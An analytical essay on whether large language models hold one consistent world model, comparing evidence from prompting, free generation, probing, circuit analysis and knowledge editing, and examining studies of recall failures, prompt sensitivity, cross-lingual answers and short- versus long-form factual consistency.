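# Does a language model hold one consistent world model, or several that different access methods reach?

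## What would it mean for a language model to hold one world model?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. After training on a very large body of writing, it can reproduce many facts, and researchers can find out which in several ways. They can ask the model a question, let it write at length, train a second program to read its internal activity, study its parameters, or change those parameters and see how its answers change. These access methods often give conflicting results about the same fact. The model may have a single picture of the world that each method measures with some error, several partial pictures, or no lasting picture.

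In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) illustrate a mismatch with the example of a model that correctly answers "When was Einstein born?" but gives a different date when it writes about Einstein's life. They measured this kind of mismatch in 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They call it a failure to retrieve knowledge that the model has stored, as distinct from a knowledge gap, where both answers are wrong.

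That description assumes that the model stores one date, which it retrieved when answering the question but not when writing the essay. The model might instead store two records of Einstein's birth, one it uses to answer questions and one it uses to write biographical prose. In that case, retrieval worked both times. We can't tell from the two answers alone which of these is true.

### How a model gets from text to an answer

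A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the arithmetic compactly. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds something to the vector it receives:

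$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", only this block can carry information about the tower to the last word, where the model has to predict "Paris". The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) reviews evidence that feed-forward blocks act somewhat like a lookup table, taking in a representation of a subject and returning properties associated with it, such as a location.

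After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. So when a model writes an essay, everything it has already written, including any wrong date, becomes input for the next token.

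Training sets a model's parameters, called weights, which stay the same whatever text comes in. The model computes its hidden states, the vectors $h_\ell$, afresh for each text. A fact that the model can produce without help from the prompt must have left some trace in the weights, but it appears in the hidden states only when a text triggers its recall.

In most experiments, researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Einstein, date of birth, 14 March 1879). *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses triples because they are easy to grade and leave little room for ambiguity. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) instead treats facts as whole propositions, since many of the facts in its data involve several relations at once. Results about triples therefore cover only the most neatly structured part of what a model might know.

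### What counts as a world model

The idea of a world model predates artificial intelligence as a field. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it, according to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Whether language models have such a model is in dispute. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, quoted in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, holds that a network trained to predict text accurately learns a compressed, usable representation of the world that produced the text. Quanta Magazine instead reports that language models learn "bags of heuristics", which are many disconnected rules of thumb, some of which may contradict each other.

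Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a testable definition and explains it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera turns the room into images, and a network turns the images into motor commands. The network can be split at a middle layer, so that the first half computes hidden states from the images and the second half computes commands from those states. The candidate world model is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it.

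There are two routes from the living room to that floor plan. A person could draw it by looking at the room. Or one could go the long way round, through the camera and the first half of the network, and then apply a simple read-out function to the hidden states. The network contains the world model if both routes arrive at the same floor plan. In symbols,

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

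where $\varphi_1$ is the direct route from world to model, $\alpha$ is the camera, $f_1$ is the first half of the network and $g$ is the read-out.

The read-out $g$ has to be simple. If it could be any function, every network would contain a world model of almost anything its input reveals, because $g$ itself could compute that model. Li and colleagues therefore restrict $g$ to a class fixed in advance, typically linear functions, and ask that $\varphi_1$ also be simple, or at least something a person can understand.

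They add two conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly off the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so finding a map of cities in the hidden states doesn't by itself show that the network built one. A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function could read it off the output. This excludes cases like a network whose job is to label the mood of a text, which will obviously represent mood somewhere inside.

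For what follows, the most important condition is that the world model be "causal", meaning that some aspect of the output depends on it. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron determined the tone but not the next character. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a world model inside ChatGPT that determines its whole output.

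A world model is an internal structure that represents some part of the world and that the system uses to produce its outputs. Good answers don't prove that a system has one. A program could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see little point in calling that a model of the game. They expect the equation to hold only approximately in real networks, and they think many networks combine a world model with assorted heuristics.

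Li and colleagues also define a local world model, one that operates only for some states of the world. They have in mind an earlier experiment on a language model tuned to follow descriptions of actions in a small, constrained setting. Its hidden states tracked the situation, but there was no evidence that the same structure explained any of the model's behaviour on other text. They speculate that local models like this are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

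If they are right, asking whether a language model holds one world model or several means asking how its local world models fit together. The definition allows two of them to cover the same subject. For example, one might operate when the text looks like a quiz and another when it looks like a biography, and the two might give different accounts of Einstein's birth. A language model would hold one world model in a demanding sense only if it were globally consistent, meaning that everything it holds about the world, whatever method is used to reach it, could be true together. The definition also doesn't specify how a world model is stored. Under it, the world model is in the hidden states, which exist only while the network is processing something, and the weights are just the functions that compute those states.

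### Five ways of getting at a fact

Prompting gives the model a question or an incomplete sentence and records either its answer or the probabilities it assigns to candidate answers. It also assumes that the chosen wording is a fair way to ask. Gekhman and colleagues note that a model's answer can vary with the phrasing and with the decoding procedure, which may produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a right one higher probability. They therefore collect many candidate answers, pair each correct one with each plausible wrong one, and count the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If a model scores the right birth year above three of four wrong years, it gets 0.75 for that question. Their definition averages over every paraphrase of the question, but their experiment used one wording per fact because it already needed a lot of computation.

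In free generation, a model responds to a broad request, such as one for an essay, with a long text. Someone then has to extract the claims and check them. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used another language model for the checking, which introduces errors of its own. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* notes that, in sentence completion, a model can continue a text in many reasonable ways that never mention the fact in question. The same is true of essays, so one that omits a person's birth date is no evidence that the model lacks the date.

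A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and returns a label or a score, such as the probability that a statement is true. Gekhman and colleagues gave their probe the hidden states for a question together with a candidate answer, in three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used its scores in the same pairwise count, which makes the probe directly comparable with prompting. But a probe has to be trained on labelled examples, so its results may reflect what it learned in training rather than the model's knowledge. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023) identify this as the method's main weakness in their survey, *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*. (They also use "probing" to include prompting, as does much of the older literature.) Gekhman and colleagues require that the tested facts be kept out of the probe's training data, which removes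 the crudest version of the problem. However, hidden states have so many dimensions that a linear probe may well still find some pattern in them that the rest of the network never uses.

Parameter inspection takes the weights, usually along with some texts to run through them, and returns a set of components that seem responsible for an answer. A common procedure is to switch components off. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues set the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) or feed-forward block to zero and measured how far the score of the correct token fell:

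$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{intact}} - \text{score}_{\text{switched off}}}{\text{score}_{\text{intact}}}$$

They then collected components in order of importance until the set, called a circuit, recovered at least 90 percent of the original score. Finding a circuit doesn't show that the fact is stored there, because a component can be essential to an answer simply by carrying information from one position to another. The procedure can also miss components that store the fact, because if a model holds the fact twice, switching off one copy may change very little.

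Editing changes a model's weights to replace one fact with another, and someone can then question the altered model. Budding describes a method that can change "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". It treats a feed-forward block in a middle layer as a store of keys and values, with the tower as the key and its properties as the value, and writes in a new pair. The method relies on a theory of how the model stores facts, so any error in that theory also affects the edit. Cao and colleagues list other approaches, such as constrained further training, that assume less about where a fact is stored, which makes it harder to say what a successful edit reveals about where the fact was.

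People outside the companies that build frontier models can generally study them only through prompting and free generation, because the other methods need access to hidden states or weights. Evidence from probes, inspection and editing comes mostly from much smaller open-weight models.

### Content, storage and mechanism

Whether a model has one body of knowledge or several involves at least three questions. The first is whether the content agrees, so that every method gives, for example, the same date for an event. The second is whether the storage is shared, so that every method depends on the same weights. The third is whether the model uses the same mechanism, meaning the same sequence of internal steps, each time it produces a given fact.

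Most combinations of these are possible. A model can store a birth date in two places and still give the same date in answers and essays, as long as the copies agree. It can also store the date once and give two different answers, if writing a long essay garbles the recall. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that one model can retrieve the same fact through several distinct computational paths in different regions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that different parameters support the same fact when the task changes. This is evidence about how facts are stored, but it leaves open whether the contents conflict.

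A shared mechanism doesn't guarantee shared storage either. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that, on average, 73 percent of the attention heads tied to a particular task were common to two styles of prompt. This is good evidence that a model handles different phrasings of one task with partly the same mechanism. But similar tasks, including different kinds of factual question, also share many of these heads, so the heads seem to have more to do with the kind of request than with any particular date.

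Behaviour alone will not settle how a model stores what it knows. Budding illustrates this with a test from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a small network completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one version, every sentence about the Eiffel Tower passes through a common causal factor on its way to "Paris". In another, the network has memorised each sentence separately with its answer. The two versions behave identically until someone intervenes on the network's internals. Changing the common factor alters the answers to all the Eiffel Tower sentences, while changing one memorised pair alters only one answer.

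Davies himself doubted that neural networks could pass. A word like "coffee" produces a somewhat different pattern of activity in each context, so there may be nothing constant for a common factor to respond to. Budding replies that language models place similar inputs close together in vector space, and that this may be enough. Budding supports this with edits that carried over to paraphrases, but calls the evidence preliminary. That seems right, since carrying over to paraphrases of a sentence is a much weaker test than carrying over from a question to an essay.

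### Three views and what they predict

On the single-store view, a model has one body of knowledge, and each access method reads it imperfectly. Sutskever's claim about a compressed representation of the world is close to this view. The view relies on distinguishing encoding, which is storing a fact in the weights, from recall, which is producing the fact when a question calls for it. On this view, the model encodes Einstein's date once and fails to recall it in the essay.

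The several-stores view holds that a model has partly separate bodies of knowledge, which different methods reach. The essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* argues for something like this view, claiming that language models contain many implicit models of the world and switch between them as the context changes. Having many models isn't a defect in itself, since a biologist thinking about hormones doesn't work from particle physics. The essay objects that language models switch incoherently, without a clear boundary between, say, fantasy and physics. In a reply to a reader, the author calls the result "a bunch of fragments". The reader had proposed instead that models state falsehoods largely because the people who rate their answers during training reward an attempt over an admission of ignorance. If so, false statements are poor evidence of fragmentation, because a model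 with one coherent store would make them too.

On the built-on-demand view, a language model has no standing picture of the world to read. Jacob Andreas gives the reasoning in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). People with different beliefs and aims wrote the training text, and the model learns a smoothed version of everything they wrote. It therefore starts a text without commitment to any set of beliefs, and the context narrows down what a hypothetical author of that text would believe. On this view the weights must still hold a great deal of information, but only a context settles which of it the model treats as true. The boundary with the several-stores view is blurry, and the "fragments" essay, which compares language models to improvising actors, is a borderline case. The useful difference is that separate stores should be few and stable, while pictures built on demand can vary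 as finely as contexts do.

| View | Shared errors | Spread of an edit | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single store | A false belief shows up as the same wrong answer under every method; other mismatches look like noise | Reaches every way of asking, and conclusions that depend on the fact | Irrelevant context makes recall better or worse but doesn't install a rival answer |
| Several stores | Wrong answers repeat within one way of asking and differ between ways | Reaches requests that use the edited store and stops at the others | Answers jump between a few stable alternatives |
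| Built on demand | Wrong answers recur where contexts suggest the same kind of author | Fades as the new context grows less like the one used for the edit | Answers shift by degrees, with no default to return to |

Defenders of either view can explain away results that don't fit it. They can save the single-store view by blaming every mismatch on a bad reading, or the several-stores view by positing another store for each anomaly, until the model becomes Davies's memorised list. The predictions therefore test the views better together than separately, and each column needs to be interpreted with some care.

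A test for shared errors has to compare the wrong answers with each other. The alignment score that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use doesn't do this. It counts "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" as aligned because both miss the correct "264 to 241 BCE". That suits their purpose, but two different mistakes are little evidence of one false belief. Even identical mistakes may be weak evidence if the mistake is common in the training text, since the model could have learned it separately in each of several stores. An unusual error that recurs under every access method would be much stronger evidence.

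Editing a stored fact is the closest thing to Davies's test, and a positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a favourable case, an architecture that passes repeatedly over a single addressable memory. In every case tested, when a question required two facts in sequence, the model read the second fact from the same memory site that it used when asked for that fact directly. Changing that one stored copy should therefore also change the conclusions that rest on it. Ordinary language models have no such labelled memory, so if an edit to one of them fails to spread, there may be a second copy, or the edit may have been made in the wrong place.

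*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does after text has accumulated before the question. Such a shift is compatible with the single-store view if the text gave the model a reason to change its answer. It is stronger evidence against that view when the added words carry no evidence about the fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) comes close to testing this. It gave 31 models passages that contradicted what they had memorised, and found that the phrasing of the question alone could change the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, though that is an extreme value, not a typical one. A single store could still explain this result, because some phrasings may lead the model to answer from the passage and others from memory. That explanation would not work if rewording a prompt with no contradicting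 passage changed the model's answer from one confident date to another.

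## Does a model give the same fact however the question is put?

The earliest tests used cloze prompts, which are sentences with a blank to fill. LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, gives a model sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and counts the fact as known if the model's most probable word for the blank is correct. Later studies focused on the part of LAMA that covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts and one hand-written sentence per relation. The model tested was usually BERT, an early language model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it.

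Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model may answer a prompt wrongly because it learned the fact from quite different wording. A failure on one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the fact, and the score from any one prompt is only a lower bound on what the model knows. The researchers gathered alternative prompts by taking phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object, and by translating prompts into German and back. They used a separate set of facts to choose among these prompts.

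With the hand-written prompts, the smaller version of BERT produced 31.1 percent of the facts. Using the best single prompt for each relation raised this to 34.1 percent, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6 percent. If a fact counts whenever any of the prompts produces it, the figure is 52.6 percent, though BERT then has dozens of chances to guess correctly by luck. Some of the differences came from tiny changes in wording. Replacing "in" with "at" in "x plays in y position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points, although what BERT had learned about players' positions is unlikely to have depended on the preposition.

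The lower-bound argument holds only if a correct answer came from the model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that this condition can fail once someone tunes the prompt on example facts. The tuning facts didn't overlap with the test facts, but the two sets shared regularities. A simple word-counting classifier trained only on the tuning facts, with no language model, got 24.6 percent of LAMA right. It had learned, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

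Zhong and colleagues also tuned prompts for a network with BERT's architecture but random weights, which had learned no facts. Their own tuning method, which searches over input vectors instead of words, still produced prompts that got some correct answers, mostly by eliciting the most common answer for the relation every time. They then split LAMA into about 10,500 facts that they could predict from the tuning data and about 23,500 that they couldn't. The best single prompts from Jiang and colleagues beat the hand-written ones by 5.5 points on the predictable facts but by only 1.3 points on the others. So a good part of the apparent improvement may have come from information that tuning had added to the prompts. But Zhong and colleagues' own prompts gained 8.7 points on the harder facts, which suggests that better prompts can retrieve some facts that poor ones miss.

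### Facts a model can complete but not answer

Chat models answer questions directly, so a cloze sentence isn't needed to get a fact out of them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* instead uses completion to test whether a fact is in the model at all. Its benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

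Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia passage from just before Paterson's name, and in the other, it gets the same passage followed by a question about the bassist. Four more test knowledge, without the passage. Two wordings of a direct question ask for the bassist, and two wordings of a reverse question give Paterson's name and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

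The study covers 13 models from OpenAI and Google, each with and without "thinking", meaning that the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. Each model answered every question eight times, which came to about 4.5 million answers, and another language model graded them. The grade for a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A model encodes a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four knowledge questions, so part of the distance between encoding and knowing comes from the stricter standard. The encoding test never allows thinking, because a model could use it to work out an answer that it hadn't stored.

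Each fact then falls into one of five profiles for a given model. The table gives the percentage of facts in each.

| Model | Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | Recall failure: encoded, not known even with thinking | Recall with thinking: encoded, known only with thinking | Direct recall: encoded, known without thinking | Inference: not encoded, known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
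| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98.1 percent of the facts, GPT-5 encodes 95.3 percent, and the newer GPT-5.2 encodes 92.1 percent. Yet without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 25.8 percent of all the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 fails on 33.7 percent. (The paper's introduction gives a range of 25 to 33 percent for frontier models, but its full results support 26 to 34.) In the open-weight Gemma models, by contrast, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters mostly fills in missing facts, and recall failures become a larger share of the remaining errors.

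Gemini 3 Pro also encodes many rare facts that it does not directly recall. It encodes 94.5 percent of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages in the sample, against 99.5 percent from the most-visited fifth. Among the facts it encodes, it directly recalls 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they encode but can't recall directly, and less than 20 percent of the facts that they don't encode. That difference is the main reason to believe that thinking helps a model find a stored answer. Thinking also made the correct answer appear more consistently across the eight attempts, which would not happen if it only produced more varied answers, one of which happened to be right. The model might also infer the answer from related facts, which is harder to rule out because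 a model that hasn't stored one fact about an obscure band probably hasn't stored related facts either. Inference would therefore also recover fewer of the facts that the model doesn't encode.

How strongly this supports a single store depends on what "encoded" means. The test shows that a model can produce the fact after roughly a hundred words of the right Wikipedia article. The passages don't seem to give many answers away, since Gemma 3 1B completes only 14.3 percent of them, though a stronger model could infer more answers from the same clues. But completing an article is itself an access method. On the several-stores view, the article could have reached a store that holds the fact, while the question reached one that lacks it.

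### Rewording, reversing and multiple choice

The study compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more conversational versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. BERT was much more sensitive to phrasing, as its trouble with prepositions showed. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark from the years between BERT and this study, found fairly small effects. Changing the prompt's format moved GPT-4o's performance by about 2 percent and that of the older Llama 2 13B by 6.5 percent.

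But these results are about overall scores. If rewording the questions turns a hundred right answers wrong and a hundred wrong answers right, the score stays the same. A model could pass all 104 tests and still answer the two versions of many questions differently. To show that wording doesn't matter for individual facts, researchers would have to count how many answers change between right and wrong when the question is reworded, and compare that with how many change when the same wording is repeated.

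The direction of a question affects whether a model gives the right answer. Without thinking, GPT-5 answers 82.9 percent of direct questions and 74 percent of reverse questions about facts it encodes. With thinking, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models, and there was little difference for the other four. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only at recalling it.

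I don't think a multiple-choice question can show that a model stores a fact in "both directions", if that means that the name Paterson leads the model to the band. The question lists "Love and Money" as an option, so the model can go from each band to its bassist, which is the direction it learned, and pick the band that fits. It could answer correctly even if it stored the fact only in that direction.

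### Supplying the first token

If a model has stored an answer but can't get to it, a small hint should help. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models such a hint by starting the reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. They compare this to giving people the first sound of a word that is on the tip of their tongue. They tested 16 open-weight models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three English question sets. Their main results leave out single-token answers, because for those the hint would be the whole answer.

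The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. In 13 of the 16 models, the share was between 40 and 50 percent. The largest models made fewer errors before the hint, but the share corrected was still in this range. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model.

Sok and colleagues acknowledge that a hint might let a model guess an answer it didn't know, just as a person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris. To test this, they paired questions that call for the same type of answer and swapped the hints. If one answer is Paris and the other is London, they ask each question once with "P" and once with "L". They used only questions where the model's leading candidates didn't include the right start, and they matched the pairs so that the model had given the right and wrong starts similar probabilities beforehand. Every token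 serves as the right hint for one question and the wrong hint for another, so the effects of particular tokens cancel out.

Right and wrong hints changed the models' answers about equally often (74 and 78 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B). Sok and colleagues also measured how confidently the models continued from each hint, based on how concentrated the probabilities were over the rest of the answer. The four models in this test continued more confidently from the right hint in 60 to 67 percent of cases, where chance would give 50. With well over a thousand questions per model, this result is unlikely to be due to chance, and for Llama 3.1 8B it held when answer types were matched more finely. This modest preference shows that the models associate the question with the right answer to some degree, which may fall well short of having the fact.

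Sok and colleagues also compared the hint with sampled reasoning. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning and tried each question sixteen times, it was right at least once for 77 percent of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all its errors. They treat at least one success in sixteen as the criterion for encoding used in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, but that study's encoding test excludes reasoning and requires a majority of correct answers, which is a much stricter requirement.

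On the single-store view, the model has the answer but fails to start it. That explains the corrected errors well, but the effect of the wrong hints less well. When a model was unsure, it usually built a new answer of the right type around whatever start it received, as the built-on-demand view predicts. Its preference for the right start suggests that it had something to build from, but without a hint, that preference was rarely enough to produce the right answer. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the right one.

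### Asking for an answer and reading the probabilities

A model's answer shows only which option it ranked first, so rewording a question can change the answer without changing the probability of the correct option. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, BERT had to name the company that developed DirectX, which is Microsoft software. Its first choice was Intel after "DirectX is developed by" and Microsoft after "DirectX is created by". The probability of "Microsoft" was about 11 percent both times (converted from natural logarithms), while the probability of "Intel" fell from about 35 percent to 10 percent.

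Sok and colleagues found many near misses of this kind. In 43 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the right first token was among the leading candidates that together held 95 percent of the probability. The hint corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right first token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand. The model's knowledge of a fact therefore looks more like a matter of degree than all or nothing.

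Token probabilities can also mislead, because a model may divide its probability among several ways of writing the same answer, making each look unlikely. Most companies don't release these probabilities for their models, which is one reason *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* relies on repeated answers instead.

Another option is to show the model a statement and ask whether it is true. This is still a prompt rather than direct access to the model's knowledge, because the model has to turn whatever it has stored into a verdict. *BeHonest* checked whether models endorsed their own earlier answers. Qwen1.5 14B did so only 44.4 percent of the time, the lowest rate among the models tested, while the two GPT models were fairly consistent. A low rate could mean that answering and judging draw on different information or that a small model is bad at judging, and an endorsement rate can't distinguish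 the two.

### The same question in another language

Translating a question changes almost every token in the prompt but keeps the fact the same. Sok and colleagues tested their models on a benchmark with questions in seven languages. Without hints, Llama 3.1 8B answered 37.9 percent correctly in English, 27.5 percent in Spanish and 9.3 percent in Arabic. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 52.4, 47.7 and 28.4 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because these figures exclude single-token answers, and which answers are single tokens depends on the language. But the gaps are so large that this probably doesn't explain them.

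The first-token hint helped every model in every language. It added 15.2 points to the larger Llama model's score in Arabic, so some of the failures there may be failures to start an answer, though here too the model could have guessed from the hint. Comparing gains across languages is risky because the first token in non-Latin scripts is often a single character, and a Russian letter reveals much less of an answer than a Chinese character. Models did relatively well in Russian without the hint and gained relatively little from it.

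We can't tell from accuracy whether the languages share a store of facts. Llama might hold one set of facts and recall them poorly when the question is in Arabic, or it might have learned a separate, smaller set from Arabic text. Either would lower the Arabic score, so it is more useful to look at which wrong answers the model gives.

### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

Two separate stores will often hold the same right answer, because both were learned from text about the same world, but they are much less likely to share a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time in each of two languages, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If both languages read one store without error, the model gives the same right answer on 80 percent of questions and the same wrong answer on 20 percent. If they use two independent stores, it gives the same right answer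 on 64 percent ($0.8 \times 0.8$) and the same wrong answer on only 0.4 percent ($0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.1$).

A shared right answer is therefore only 1.25 times as likely with one store as with two, so it is very weak evidence for a single store, whereas a shared wrong answer is 50 times as likely. The ratio for wrong answers will be smaller in real cases. It falls to 10 if both stores fail on the same hard questions, and to about 6 if one popular misconception accounts for nine-tenths of the mistakes, even when the failures are independent.

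In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) tested GPT-4o and found that it made consistent mistakes regardless of the prompt's exact phrasing or language. But its answers were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information. Wolfram and Schein suggest that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect a single universal world model.

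The agreement across languages is good evidence of a common source, but that source could be a habit of guessing rather than a stored false fact. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT guessed that people with Italian-sounding names were born in Rome. A model with that habit would repeat the same mistake in every phrasing, and perhaps in every language, without having stored anything about the person.

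The several-stores view predicts the inconsistency across different kinds of prompt. The single-store view may also explain it, because a different kind of prompt may require extra steps, and each step can go wrong. Suppose a model places a city ten degrees too far north whenever someone asks for its latitude, and someone then asks whether that city is further north than another that really lies five degrees above it. If the model works from the latitude it states, it should wrongly answer yes. An occasional correct answer would tell us little, since it could come from an error in the extra steps. But if the model reliably gives the right order while still stating the wrong latitude, such errors can't easily explain it, because random errors don't reliably turn a false premise into a true conclusion. The comparison must be drawing on something other than the stated latitude.

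## Does free writing draw on the same facts as short answers?

Most tests of what a model knows use short questions, but people mostly read what models write at length. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues built a benchmark called SLAQ to compare models' answers in the two settings. They took 600 topics from Wikipedia, half from popular pages and half from obscure ones, had a language model write five factual questions about each, and checked the questions by hand. Each of their 16 models answered every question twice, once as a separate question and once in a long query that combined all five on the topic. The long query about the Punic Wars, for example, asks when the first war occurred, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the Carthaginian general in the second war was, and what he famously brought to Italy.

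This free writing is fairly constrained, because the query lists the facts to include, and a model that leaves one out has failed to answer it.

Most of the models got 30 to 50 percent of the facts right in each format, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Nearly every model was either right in both formats or wrong in both on 73 to 78 percent of the facts.

### How much of the agreement is chance

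Two formats that had nothing to do with each other would also agree quite often. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time in each format (an illustrative figure from the middle of the range). If the formats were independent, both answers would be right for 16 percent of facts and both wrong for 36 percent, so they would agree 52 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect:

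$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.48$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which I have put at 75 percent, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The formats therefore achieve about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues infer from the narrow range of scores that this level of consistency is intrinsic to modern language models and doesn't improve with scale. The chance correction makes that doubtful. They also report the share of facts a model got right in both formats minus the share it got wrong in both, which runs from −0.01 for one model to −0.51 for another. Adding one and halving the result gives a model's average accuracy, which is about 50 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second. If each model had 75 percent agreement and equal accuracy in both formats, kappa would be 0.50 for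 the first and 0.32 for the second. After the correction, the more accurate model would be noticeably more consistent, despite the same raw score.

Two separate stores can agree more often than chance because some facts are easier than others. Suppose a model has two independent stores, and each is right on 60 percent of popular facts and 20 percent of obscure ones. The stores would agree on 52 percent of the popular facts and 68 percent of the obscure ones. The average is 60 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.17. A wider spread in difficulty would raise kappa further.

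Grading errors, on the other hand, make the formats look less consistent than they are. The language model that graded the answers agreed with a human on 92 percent of short answers and 94.8 percent of long ones. If its mistakes in the two formats were independent, it would mistake a match for a mismatch, or the reverse, on about 12 percent of facts. A true mismatch rate of 17 percent would then look like 25 percent.

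SLAQ's biggest limitation is that it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. In the 40 percent example, both answers are wrong for 47.5 percent of the facts. These facts make up well over half of the agreement, and the study doesn't measure how often the two wrong answers match.

### Separate knowledge or trouble with long answers?

Accuracy in the long answers fell steadily from 51.3 percent for the first fact requested to 30.1 percent for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several facts at once puts a growing load on the model and makes recall worse. If they are right, the model has one store of facts but retrieves them less reliably as the answer goes on.

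But the first questions were probably also easier. Most models got no more than half of the short questions right. If all five positions were equally hard, models would therefore typically have done better on the first fact in the long query than on the same fact asked alone, and load can't explain an improvement. The other parts of the long query may have given useful clues, but it seems more likely that the question writer tended to start with basic facts. The study doesn't report short-answer accuracy for each position, which would settle this.

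Right and wrong answers also came in streaks. After four right answers in a row, the chance that the next was right rose from a baseline of 30 percent to 57 percent. After three wrong answers, it fell from 45 percent to 24 percent. The researchers interpret this as momentum, in which earlier errors cause later ones. That is plausible, since a model takes its own earlier words as input, but the streaks could also come from the topic. A model that has just given four correct facts about the Punic Wars is probably writing about a topic on which it is usually accurate, and its short answers on that topic would show streaks too. A better test would insert a wrong answer into the model's text and measure how often the next answer was right.

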